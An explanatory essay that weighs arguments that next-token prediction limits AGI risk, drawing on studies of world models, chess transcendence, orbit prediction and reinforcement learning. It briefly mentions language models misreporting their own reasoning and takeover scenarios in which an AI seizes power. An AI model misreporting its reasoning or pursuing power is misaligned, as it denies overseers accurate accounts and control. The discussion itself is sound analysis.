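# Whether the limits of language models bound the danger of artificial general intelligence

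## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a computer system that can do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of cognitive work that humans do. Researchers disagree about how soon anyone will build one and how dangerous it would be. Some people argue that AGI is distant, weak or not very dangerous. They reason from basic facts about large language models (the text-producing programs behind ChatGPT and Claude) and about the physical world in which any machine has to work.

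*Why I am No Longer an AI Doomer*, a 2025 post on the blog Deep Dish, argues that AGI will be a very different kind of algorithm from a language model, so fears based on how language models behave are misplaced. (A "doomer" expects advanced AI to wipe out humanity or come close to it.) According to the post, developers train language models almost exclusively to predict the next piece of text, and this training does not supply two things a true AGI would need. One is agency, meaning goals of its own that it acts on. The other is creativity in the sense used by the physicist David Deutsch, meaning the ability to come up with new explanations. The post also argues that a language model has nothing at stake, because it has no equivalent of blood pressure or body temperature to keep within a safe range, and so nothing would move it to act on the world. When a reader brought up models that misreport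 their own reasoning, Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* replied that such problems are real but have no bearing on AGI.

This argument is more careful than the old jibe that language models are just autocomplete. Deep Dish grants that getting better at predicting text forced the models to work out causes and form some internal model of the world. The follow-up describes its theory of agency as "more like a strong hunch than anything else". How well the hunch supports the argument depends partly on how developers build these systems.

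### How developers build a current system

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. In pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, the developer runs a very large body of text through the model, which predicts the next token at every position by computing a probability for each token on the list. Yann LeCun, who started Meta's AI research laboratory, explains in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* (2024) that this is feasible for text because the list is finite, which makes the probabilities easy to compute. He says nobody knows how to do the same properly for all the possible next frames of a video.

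Take the sentence "If you are thirsty, drink a glass of ___", an example from Deep Dish. A half-trained model might give these probabilities (the figures are invented):

| Next token | Probability | Loss if this token really comes next |
|---|---|---|
| water | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| milk | 0.08 | 2.53 |
| juice | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| wine | 0.03 | 3.51 |
| liquid (as in "liquid mercury") | 0.0001 | 9.21 |
| all other tokens together | 0.0399 | varies |

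Loss, as Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* explains it, measures how far a model's predictions were from reality. In the table it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. If the text continues with "water", the loss is −ln 0.80, or 0.22, and the training procedure shifts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that "water" gets slightly more probability next time. If the text continues with "liquid", the loss is 9.21 and the correction is larger. Over a text of N tokens, pretraining pushes down the average:

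L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability that the model gives to the token at position t, given all the tokens before it. Every token supplies a correction, and there are a great many of them. LeCun's estimate in 2024 was about 10¹³ tokens, which would take a person reading eight hours a day some 170,000 years.

The model uses the same predictions to write text. Software draws one token from the distribution, with more likely tokens drawn more often, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model for the next draw.

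After pretraining, a language model can continue documents but is not yet a very good assistant, so developers train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a person or an automatic checker scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers also train models to write out a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that comes before an answer. Each token of that reasoning goes back into the input, so a longer chain gives the model more computation to work on the problem and somewhere to keep partial results. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, together with chatbots, as a landmark discovery of 2022 and chain of thought as one of 2024.

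Deep Dish calls this later training a very thin layer on top of prediction. Borretti, in *The Education of a Doomer*, writes that reinforcement learning has been the main technique for advancing the frontier since about 2024. Both could be right, because pretraining could supply most of a model's knowledge while reinforcement learning supplies most of the recent gains. Reinforcement learning also changes what the model's probabilities mean. After pretraining, a probability of 0.80 for "water" estimates how often "water" comes next in human text, but after enough reinforcement learning it reflects how well answers with "water" at that point have scored. The word "predictor" then describes the system's output format, which is still one token at a time, more than its training.

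The last step is to connect the model to tools. Engineers use "agent" to mean a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act, see the result and act again. For example, when asked to repair a broken program, the model writes a command that runs the program's tests. Ordinary software executes the command and pastes the output into the model's input. The model reads the error, changes the code, and runs the tests again.

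Deep Dish uses a more demanding definition of an agent when it denies that language models are agents. It requires at least a reward signal that stays on (a deployed model's weights are frozen), a persistent state in which to pursue objectives, and some way of intervening in reality to bring it closer to what the agent wants. A coding agent can clearly intervene, and it has a makeshift persistent state if it keeps notes in files, but it usually has no standing reward signal. Ali Afroz, a reader of the blog, objected that this hardly matters, because a system that behaves as if it had goals is as worrying as one that has them. Deep Dish replied that such imitation may not be fundamentally impossible, but that neither is a smashed coffee cup reassembling itself on the desk. This reply treats the imitation as unlikely, which is a weaker claim than the original post's, which called the chasm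 between predicting reality and controlling it unbridgeable.

### AGI, first principles and bounds

People also define AGI in different ways. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists eight kinds of definition from a 2023 Google DeepMind survey, including passing for human in conversation, possessing consciousness, learning new tasks and doing economically valuable work. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, requires thinking, planning and learning at a human level of competence. It lists six problems, including continual learning and reliability, on which it says language models have made no progress. Deep Dish also requires desires and whims. A machine that could do every office job but wanted nothing would come close to AGI by the definition that opened this section, which is based on cognitive work, but would fail Deep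 Dish's test. So a proof that language models will never be AGI in Deep Dish's sense would not settle whether they could do most of what people worry about AGI doing.

A first-principles argument derives what AI can or cannot do from mathematics, physics or the design of the system, rather than from measured trends. If the derivation is sound, next month's model cannot overturn it. When such an argument fails, it is usually because the derivation does not apply to the systems people build. Enthusiasts have this problem as often as sceptics do. One of their favourite arguments starts from the theorem that some neural network can approximate any reasonably well-behaved function as closely as one likes. The brain computes some function, so they conclude that a neural network can do what a brain does. Ben Chugg of the podcast Increments, whom Deep Dish quotes at length, accepts the theorem but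 rejects this use of it. The network may have to be exponentially large, and the theorem guarantees only that a suitable network exists, not that anyone is training one. An impossibility proof about an idealised network needs the same scrutiny.

Many of these arguments end in a bound, a level of capability or harm that supposedly cannot be exceeded. Few people doubt that some bound exists. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects: Daily Life Among the Jupiter Brains* (Sandberg, 1999) reviews the limits that physics sets on the density, speed, size, energy dissipation and communication of any thinking thing, whatever its motives or technology. But the objects it sketches within those limits are vastly more powerful than any human mind, so a bound that high is not reassuring. To reassure, an argument has to include a rough estimate of where the bound lies.

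### Four things a limit can apply to

It also has to say what the bound is a bound on.

Some limits come from the training objective. In the Fridman interview, LeCun says that a system most probably cannot build a full model of the world by predicting words, because language carries too little information. If he is right, this limits systems that learn only by predicting words, but developers can also train systems on video or with reinforcement learning.

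Other limits come from the architecture, the design of the network itself, however it is trained. *The AI Race*, a journal article, argues that current neural-network designs are a poor basis for AGI. Its requirements for AGI include a long-term memory of past problems and solutions, so that the system does not repeat its mistakes. LeCun makes a similar point about planning at several levels. Someone going from New York to Paris breaks the trip into reaching the airport and catching a plane, then breaks the first of those into finding a taxi, and so on down to muscle movements. He thinks this kind of planning needs a purpose-built design, and that in 2024 nobody knew how to train one. Overcoming these limits requires a new design, and how long that takes depends on research.

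A limit on a deployed system has to hold for everything the user can switch on: the model together with its notes, search engine, calculator, code and any further copies of itself. That makes it much harder to show than a limit on the model alone. Deep Dish describes a language model as a brilliant amnesiac frozen at a single point in time, which is a fair description of the weights. Deep Dish acknowledges that laboratories work around the problem, for instance by lengthening the input or having the model query itself, but objects that these workarounds are monstrously inefficient. They may be, but inefficiency only affects how much the workarounds cost to run, and Deep Dish concedes that such costs change.

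Finally, some limits, such as those in Sandberg's review, apply to any intelligence, however it is designed. They also apply to humans, so they cannot by themselves show that machines will stay below the human level, or even near it.

A limit on any intelligence applies to every deployed system, but the reverse does not follow. Even if pure text prediction cannot produce some ability, concluding that a model with later training and tools also lacks it requires a further premise.

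### The five premises

With those terms in hand, the whole argument can run as follows.

1. Today's leading AI systems are next-token predictors.
2. Next-token prediction cannot yield general intelligence.
3. Nothing else will yield it soon.
4. Chips, intractable calculation and slow experiments would hold back even a general intelligence.
5. A catastrophe needs more capability than these limits allow.

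Therefore AGI is distant, weak or not very dangerous.

Most of the people who supply the premises hold only some of them. LeCun holds the first two, and has a formula for how errors accumulate token by token, but he expects AGI to come from some other design. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, holds premises 2 and 3. His *Game over. AGI is not imminent* calls language models "not the royal road" to AGI, based on events between June and October 2025, so his verdict concerns the models of that year. Tim Dettmers, who works on efficient computing at Carnegie Mellon University, supplies the part of premise 4 about chips and concludes in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that AGI will not arrive. He is not sceptical about present tools, and the MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) reports his advice as "use agents or be left behind". The computational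 physicist who blogs as titotal supplies the part of premise 4 about calculation, along with a cautious version of premise 5, which is that plans for seizing power take longer and are easier to notice if they need many experiments.

Deep Dish defends the first three premises but now doubts part of the fourth. After a debate with the hosts of Increments, the blogger was less convinced that the need to test ideas in the physical world puts humans and AGI on the same footing, since a very fast mind with access to every book could do much useful thinking between experiments. Views on premise 2 have also changed. The blogger credits an interest in agency to Sarah Constantin's 2023 essay *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer*, which Constantin has since withdrawn as written in *Rethinking AI*. She no longer doubts, as she did in the essay, that machine learning is on track to acquire whatever makes human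 intelligence special.

Other writers grant the first two premises and still reject the conclusion. An Astral Codex Ten post disputes premise 3. It supposes that AGI does need a new paradigm as big as the language model, and estimates the wait using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb on which the expected wait for the next such event equals the time since the last one. The transformer, the network design behind today's models, dates from 2017, nine years before the post. In the rule's usual form, if a years have passed since the last event, the chance of waiting more than t further years is a/(a + t). The chance that the next event has happened therefore reaches one in four at t = a/3 and one in two at t = a, which here are three and nine years. For a breakthrough on the scale of modern deep learning, which the post dates to 2010, a is 16 and the chance reaches one in four after about five years.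 That is roughly when people who expect language models to suffice think AGI will arrive.

The estimate depends on the choice of precedent. If AGI needs a break as deep as the multi-layer perceptron of 1967, an early neural network, the same formula puts the one-in-four point about twenty years away. Astral Codex Ten considers such a deep break unlikely because the human brain is itself a neural network. The rule relies on one past event per category, which is weak evidence for any date, and it doesn't account for what is being invented. Still, it is enough to weaken premise 3 as people usually assert it. "Not with this method" doesn't imply a date, so the claim that AGI is decades away needs a separate argument.

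Premise 5 turns the claim about capability into a claim about safety, and Deep Dish does not really hold it except for extinction. The same post dismisses a machine god but warns that people with malicious intent could become ten or a hundred times more effective, possibly with biological weapons, by using AI that never becomes general.

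## What a model can learn from predicting the next token

The best-known defence of premise 2, that next-token prediction cannot yield general intelligence, comes from linguistics. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and starts out knowing no English, but it is good at spotting patterns and eventually learns to predict how each person will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. Then the woman at the other end says that a bear is coming at her and asks how to make a weapon when all she has is some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail here, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

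They conclude that form, the marks on the page, is different from meaning, which ties those marks to something outside language. A system given only form therefore has no way to learn meaning. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, gave this view its slogan. It describes a language model as stringing together pieces of text that tend to go together, with no reference to what they mean. Bender discusses both papers in Weights & Biases' *Emily M. Bender — Language Models and Linguistics*.

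The octopus argument contains two claims. The first is that the system will fail when something new comes up, and the second is that it would mean nothing by even a perfect answer. Only the first, which is about behaviour, matters much for danger. If the octopus did send back good instructions for making a spear, they would help the woman just as much whether or not it meant anything by them.

The argument has turned out to be a poor predictor of behaviour. The octopus has only two people's messages to learn from, while a language model trains on trillions of words in which bears, sticks and spears appear in many combinations, and the way people combine words reflects how the world is arranged. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark that a map of the world can emerge from the numbers with which a language model represents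 its tokens. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 post in the newsletter AGI Friday, describes asking models how many faces each half of a cube has after the cube is cut in half. Facebook's old Llama model answered three, which is half of the cube's six faces. Current models answer correctly (six, for a straight cut parallel to a face). One question proves little, but the argument implies that the octopus could never learn to answer questions of this kind.

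Another objection is that models can learn a good deal from text but can't surpass the people who wrote it. On this view, if training makes a model copy human writing, the model can't become smarter than the smartest of those writers. To assess this objection, it helps to know exactly what the training rewards.

### What the loss rewards

Take one position in a text. Let q(x) be the true probability that token x comes next, given everything before it, and let p(x) be the model's probability, as in the earlier formula. The loss to expect at that position is then

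−Σ q(x) ln p(x) = −Σ q(x) ln q(x) + Σ q(x) ln [q(x)/p(x)]

where the sums run over all the tokens on the list. The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the next token is even to someone who knows the true probabilities. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

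Suppose that "water" really completes the sentence about being thirsty 90% of the time, and group all the other completions together. The model gave "water" 80%. The entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or 0.325. The model's expected loss is −0.9 ln 0.8 − 0.1 ln 0.2, or 0.362. The difference, 0.037, is the divergence. Training can remove the divergence but not the entropy.

A model reaches the lowest possible loss only if it predicts the true conditional distribution of the next token at every position. The formula for this minimum has no term for the writer's intelligence. The minimum depends on the text and whatever produced it, of which the writer is often only a small part.

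Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone by default, uses hash functions to show that predicting text can be harder than writing it. A hash function is a public recipe that turns any text into a random-looking string of fixed length. A computer can run it forwards in a tiny fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to run a good one backwards. Suppose a web page gives a hash and then the random 20-letter string that produced it. The page's author chose the string and then computed the hash, but a model predicting the page sees the hash first and has to work out the string. There are 26²⁰ possible strings, about 2 × 10²⁸, and a hash of normal length almost certainly matches only one of them. The true distribution therefore puts almost all its probability on that string. A predictor that cannot break the hash can do no better than give each letter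 a probability of one in 26, for a total loss of 20 × ln 26, or about 65, when the lowest possible loss is close to zero. Predicting the page perfectly would take more codebreaking skill than anyone is known to have had, even though writing it took no skill. This is why Yudkowsky calls these models predictors and objects to calling them imitators.

The AGI Friday post gives a less exotic example, which it credits to Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares. Doctors see patients with a new disease that none of them understands, and they write down that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later spiked a fever. They don't need a theory of the disease to write this, because they are only recording what happened. A model has to predict what comes after the cough from the text before it. It can make some progress by learning that coughs and fevers often occur together, but to keep improving it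 needs something like a theory of the disease.

### From the best predictor to a trained network

These examples describe the best possible predictor, which nobody has. For a real network, we also have to ask whether any setting of its weights would compute the right answer and whether training would find that setting. For the hash example, the answer to both questions is almost certainly no. Training makes small corrections, each of which has to lower the loss a little, and a network that had worked out half the steps of breaking a hash would usually predict the string no better than one that had worked out none, so training would have nothing to guide it toward the solution. The pattern in the case notes is much easier to learn. A network that gives fever slightly more probability when the patient keeps bats immediately predicts better, and each refinement of the pattern lowers the loss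 again. The hash example therefore refutes the claim that human ability limits prediction in principle, but the case notes are a better guide to what a network might learn.

*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, extends the argument with an example. Somewhere on the internet, a student asks a physics professor a question, and the professor thinks silently before answering. A system that could predict a novel answer of this sort the first time it appeared would have to reason about physics at least as well as the professor. That seems right, but it doesn't show that training would produce such a system. Training lowers the average loss over all tokens, and most tokens don't depend on anyone's insight. Suppose one token in ten thousand does, and a model with the professor's understanding would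 cut its loss on those tokens from 5 to 0. The average would fall by only 0.0005. Learning spelling, grammar and stock phrases lowers the average far more, so a model can do well on average while remaining poor at physics.

However, once a model has learned spelling and grammar, it can improve only by reducing the error that remains, and hard tokens account for a growing share of that error. Experiments have to show how far down the list training gets with a given amount of text and computing power. The formula does not cap the result at human level or guarantee that training will come close to the lowest possible loss.

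### When a copy outplays the originals

A theorem does support the ceiling objection. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that learns from several experts, with a randomly chosen expert answering each question in the training data. With unlimited data, the model minimizes the loss by learning the true distribution, which here is the average of the experts' answer distributions. If the model draws its answers from that distribution, its score will on average equal the average of the experts' scores, so it cannot beat the best expert.

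A model can make fewer mistakes than the people it imitates if the software stops drawing answers in proportion to their probability. Developers can set a number called the temperature, τ. The software usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose that in some chess position every player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise plays one of six bad moves, each 10% of the time. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, a model that copies the players faithfully also finds the best move 40% of the time. At 0.5 its share rises to 73%, and near zero the model almost always plays the best move, as if the players had voted for it. But if the players share a misconception and all choose the same bad move the other 60% of the time, a temperature near zero makes the model play that move almost every time.

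To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on games from the chess site Lichess. Each model trained only on games between players rated below a limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data gave the moves as text, without the board, the rules or the ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500, well above any player in their training games. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of the 1000-limit model's moves that matched the top choice of Stockfish, a strong chess program, from 22.6% to 29.6%. The model's estimated chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points on average but by more than five in a few positions, so most of the improvement probably came from avoiding occasional blunders.

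The model with the limit of 1500 did not get above 1500. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a player rated 1000 is roughly a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 is not a noisy version of one rated 2000. The stronger players' moves were less varied, which fits this explanation. They also caution that the result shows a model removing errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

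Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took the idea further in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They built a network of facts about fictional people and places, gave each simulated expert a partly wrong version of it, and trained GPT-2, an early language model, on paragraphs the experts wrote. Even when each expert knew only 20% of the facts, a model trained on 100 experts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, because the experts' mistakes were all different. At a temperature of 1, the model did only about as well as a single expert.

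Real people's mistakes are often the same, which would sink a method that relied on voting alone. But people also tend to write about what they know, and this is where the theorem's assumption that the experts are equally likely to answer every question breaks down. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can come out ahead of both without a change of temperature only if

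E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

where E is the average over the test questions, r is how well an expert does on a question and g is the expert's share of the text about it. Put plainly, each has to write more where they know more. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are right 90% of the time in their own field and 20% of the time in the other's, and each writes 90% of the text on their own field. Across both fields together each of them scores 55%. A plain copy of their combined writing scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 83%.

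Voting and expertise give the model the best available human answer on every subject at once, which is already more than any human has, but they don't give it an answer that no expert had. In Abreu and colleagues' account, the remaining way to reach such an answer is to combine facts. If one expert knows where a woman was born and another knows which river runs through that town, neither can say which river runs through her birthplace, but a model that has learned both facts might. They test the model on questions of this sort, leaving out any that a single expert could have answered. The model may succeed if linking two facts is simpler than memorising each combination separately, and if training favours the simpler solution.

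So the ceiling holds for a model that copies everyone equally on every subject and samples its answers directly from its predictions. That narrow case doesn't describe the models people use.

### The job and the worker

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks that much of this dispute confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does. His *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) compares brains with language models. Evolution selected human genes for survival and reproduction. A genome is too small to hold a language or a mother's face, so evolution produced brains that learn. According to the theory of predictive coding, brains learn largely by predicting the next sensory input and adjusting their connections when the prediction is wrong. AI companies likewise could not write out everything a model should know, so they had it learn by predicting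 tokens.

In both cases, the process produced machinery that need not work the way the process does. Selection for having children and prediction of sensations built the brain, but someone solving an equation is not thinking about how to have children or what they will sense next. Alexander says the same is true of a language model. "Next-token predictor" describes how the model was made, and you have to look inside it to learn how it works.

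Alexander describes a study in which researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, examined how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. To do this, a model must count the characters so far and compare the count with the width of the line. Using a separate internal feature for each possible count would take about a hundred features, while a single feature that grew with the count would be too imprecise. According to Alexander, Claude's solution lies between these two. It represents the count as a position along a spiral curve in six dimensions, and it compares two counts by rotating one curve against another. Nobody designed this calculation; training produced it because it predicts line breaks. It is nothing like a table of which words tend to follow which. But counting characters involves only the form of the text, so the finding doesn't contradict Bender and Koller's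 argument.

Alexander's analogy works well as a rebuttal. If learning to predict produced human thought, then "it only learned to predict, so it cannot think" also rules out human thought, and an argument that does that proves too much. The weak point is predictive coding, which is a theory of the brain and not a settled fact. But the rebuttal can do without it. Evolution rewarded nothing except leaving descendants, and it produced people who do algebraic topology. That case is not in doubt, and it is enough to show that a crude target can yield abilities far removed from it. (Alexander notes that it matches the levels up slightly wrongly, since evolution corresponds to the AI companies and not to token prediction.)

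It is a much weaker reason to expect that language models will match people. A brain predicts a stream of inputs that changes when the person acts. A toddler who pushes a cup off the table sees what happens to it. In pretraining, the text is already written, and the model's predictions don't change it. LeCun's complaint that language carries too little information is about which stream the system predicts, and Alexander's point about levels doesn't answer it. Alexander accepts that the two kinds of system will differ because of what each has learned to predict, and that some of these differences might be important. Finding out which ones are requires looking at particular models.

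### Boards, orbits and forces

Most researchers who look for internal representations of the world in language models use small artificial worlds, because there they know what the correct representation would be. The classic example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model was never shown a board, but a separate small program, called a probe, could read the position of the discs from its internal activity. When the researchers altered that activity as if a disc had changed colour, the model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. The model had built a representation of the board from moves alone and was using it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such models only learn which words go together.

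But a model that uses a board to pick legal moves may not have learned it in a form that helps with anything else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training models a little further on new tasks whose right answers depended only on the board, then checking how they generalised. If two lists of moves lead to the same board, a model that relies on the board should give the same answer for both. Their transformer did so 70% of the time after training on 20 million games, while one that started from random weights, with no training on games, scored 71%. When the boards differed, the transformer trained on games distinguished them less often than the other one. Training on games did greatly improve some other network designs on the same-board test, so part of the problem may be specific to transformers.

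Vafa and colleagues found a plausible reason. When they trained models to draw the board, the drawings often had discs in the wrong place but still allowed exactly the right legal moves. The models had tended to learn only as much of the board as they needed to predict the next move. This follows from the loss formula, which is minimized by the right next-token probabilities, however the network arrives at them. Two networks with identical losses can therefore differ considerably inside.

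Their experiment with planets is more striking. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where the planets would go next. Its R², where 1 is perfect prediction, was above 0.9999 on systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them, but it did poorly. When they searched for a formula that fit its answers, they got a different one for each of five sets of solar systems. All five were nonsense, and several did not include the distance. The same search recovered the true law when they ran it on a comparison model that had the masses, positions and velocities as inputs.

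Sceptics can fairly point to this result. Liu and colleagues looked for the cause, and what they found puts it in a different light. Part of the trouble was the tokens. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a token, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions had no more in common than two random words. Even after training, the model's internal map of space was poor, with an R² of 0.86, and a model that cannot tell how far apart two bodies are has no hope of learning a law about distance. In a simpler test, Liu and colleagues found that the error in such a map fell with the number of training tokens D and grew with the number of intervals V:

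1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33)

Doubling the number of intervals therefore requires about 2.2 times the data to keep the map as good. They avoided the problem by feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with random noise added during training so that the model learned to handle its own errors.

This gave better predictions but still no force law. The model had learned Kepler's description of orbits, which came before Newton's. It fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued along it. It computed forces accurately only when Liu and colleagues limited its input to the last two positions, which are too few to fit an ellipse. Over a short time step, the next position is roughly twice the current one minus the previous one, plus the acceleration multiplied by the square of the time step. The two positions supply everything in that sum except the acceleration, which the network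 has to work out from the planet's position. By Newton's second law, that amounts to working out the force. The table compares the two versions, using probes that read each quantity from the network's internal activity.

| | Last 2 positions | Last 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force, R² | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse, R² | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Error when predicting far ahead | larger | smaller |

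The bottom row matters most for premise 2. On these data, the ellipse predicts better than Newton's force law does, so training on prediction worked correctly even though it did not lead the model to the law. The law is useful when the same rule also has to cover tides, comets and falling apples, but data on planets circling a star do not favor it. Pretraining text has the variety that these simulations lack, and it includes thousands of textbooks that state the law, so a language model hardly needs to discover it from orbits.

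But the result supports the optimists less than it may seem to. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew that Newtonian mechanics needs only two, and they probed for force because they knew it was there to find. They say that a system able to discover laws unaided would need some further mechanism to search its own workings and write the law down. Whether prediction alone could lead a model to a law that no human has written down remains open.

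In the orbit experiments, the model hardly needed the deeper account to predict well. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan found in 2024 that next-token training can also fail to teach a model something it plainly needs for prediction. Their task uses a star-shaped map, with several paths leading out from a centre. The model gets the connections in scrambled order, along with the centre and the end of one path, and has to write out the route from the centre to that end. Only the first step is hard, because choosing the right path means tracing it back from its end. After that, the model can find each step by looking up a single connection from the one before.

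In ordinary training, the model sees the correct route so far whenever it predicts the next step. It soon learns to look up connections, which gets every step right except the first. After that, only the first step in each example can still teach it to plan, and that turned out to be too little. When it has to write a route without seeing the correct steps, it picks a path at random, so with five paths it is right about one time in five. More examples of the same kind did not help. Yet transformers learned the task easily when Bachmann and Nagarajan had them write the route backwards, from the end to the centre, because every step is then a simple lookup. Some also learned the original version when they had to produce the whole route without seeing the correct earlier steps. The network could hold the solution, and the right distribution would have had a lower loss, but showing the model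 the answer one token at a time kept training from finding it. This is a real weakness of next-token prediction as a way of learning to plan, and it counts against models that learn in no other way.

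## Training beyond prediction, and learning after training

Premise 2 is only about next-token prediction, but the developers of today's leading models follow pretraining with reinforcement learning. Premise 2 could therefore be true and still not apply to current systems, depending on what reinforcement learning adds.

### How a checkable reward changes a model

In mathematics and programming, software can usually check whether a model's attempt succeeded. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The model receives a problem and writes out a solution. A checker compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and returns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Nobody has to grade the reasoning, so developers can run a very large number of attempts.

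One common method, called GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and scores every attempt against the rest of its group:

A = (r − r̄) / σ

Here r is the attempt's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose two attempts out of eight are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then changes the weights to make the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

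This method doesn't identify which steps earned the reward, so it reinforces a mistake in a correct attempt along with every other step. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) explains why training can still remove mistakes. GRPO strengthens a habit that is more common in successes than in failures on the same problem, and weakens one that is less common. A habit of making mistakes appears mostly in failures, so GRPO weakens it.

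A model minimizes its pretraining loss by reproducing the true distribution of the text. Reinforcement learning instead gives the highest reward for getting every problem right, including problems for which no human has written down a solution, so the training text no longer limits how capable the model can become. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, became superhuman at Go by playing against itself, without training on human games.

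It still affects where the model starts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. Each reward is 0 and so is the average, so every attempt scores zero. (Developers add a tiny number to σ to avoid dividing by zero.) If a model solves some problem once in a thousand tries, a group of eight attempts contains a success only about 0.8% of the time, so the model rarely learns anything from the problems it most needs to learn from.

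### New ability, or ability that was already there

Yue and colleagues tested whether this training lets a model solve problems that it could not solve before. They compared the base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, with the same model afterwards. Each could attempt a problem k times, and the problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. A model with probability p of success on one try has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ of succeeding at least once in k tries. The following example, with two problems and invented figures, shows how much the number of tries can matter:

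| | Problem A, one try | Problem B, one try | Average, one try | Average, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The training has made this model far more useful, and it has also cost it a problem.

Yue and colleagues found much the same pattern in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. In one training run, success with a single try on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while success with 256 tries fell. Because a model with that many tries might reach a right answer by luck, the researchers also read the reasoning behind right answers to very hard problems. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems from a set of school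 mathematics. They concluded that the base model limits what its trained version can do, but found that a small model could go beyond that limit when trained on solutions written by a stronger model.

This result makes reinforcement learning look weaker, but anyone who uses it to defend premise 2 has to accept that it also makes next-token prediction look stronger. If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities that a model already has, then the model acquired them in pretraining, which is next-token prediction. The base models in the mathematics experiments had no reinforcement learning, yet given enough tries they solved competition problems with valid reasoning.

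A base model's one success in 200 tries is of little use to someone who cannot tell which answer is right. Training that makes the model succeed routinely is a large practical gain, even if it adds no new ability in Yue and colleagues' sense. They limit their conclusion to current methods and leave open whether much longer training, or training in which the model interacts with an environment over many steps, would add new abilities.

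According to Abdulsalam and colleagues, the ProRL paper, which came out a few weeks later, argues that prolonged reinforcement learning makes some problems solvable that the base model fails on even with extensive sampling. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared a later version, ProRL v2, and 19 other released models with the models they started from. Yang divided the gain in single-try accuracy into three parts. Finishing means reaching an answer before the token limit, reliability means being right once finished, and reach means solving problems on which the starting model finished all eight tries and got every one wrong, minus the reverse.

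Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang took more samples and read the solutions for 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem, and only 3.5% held up. For ProRL v2, the whole gain on physics came from finishing more solutions within about 8,000 tokens, the limit used in its training. Where the starting models already finished nearly all their solutions, the gain was mostly in reliability. Yang also examined 26 steps that had made the difference between a right solution and a wrong one. The starting model had written each step in some other attempt, and in 17 cases its wrong attempts had stated the step but failed to carry it through.

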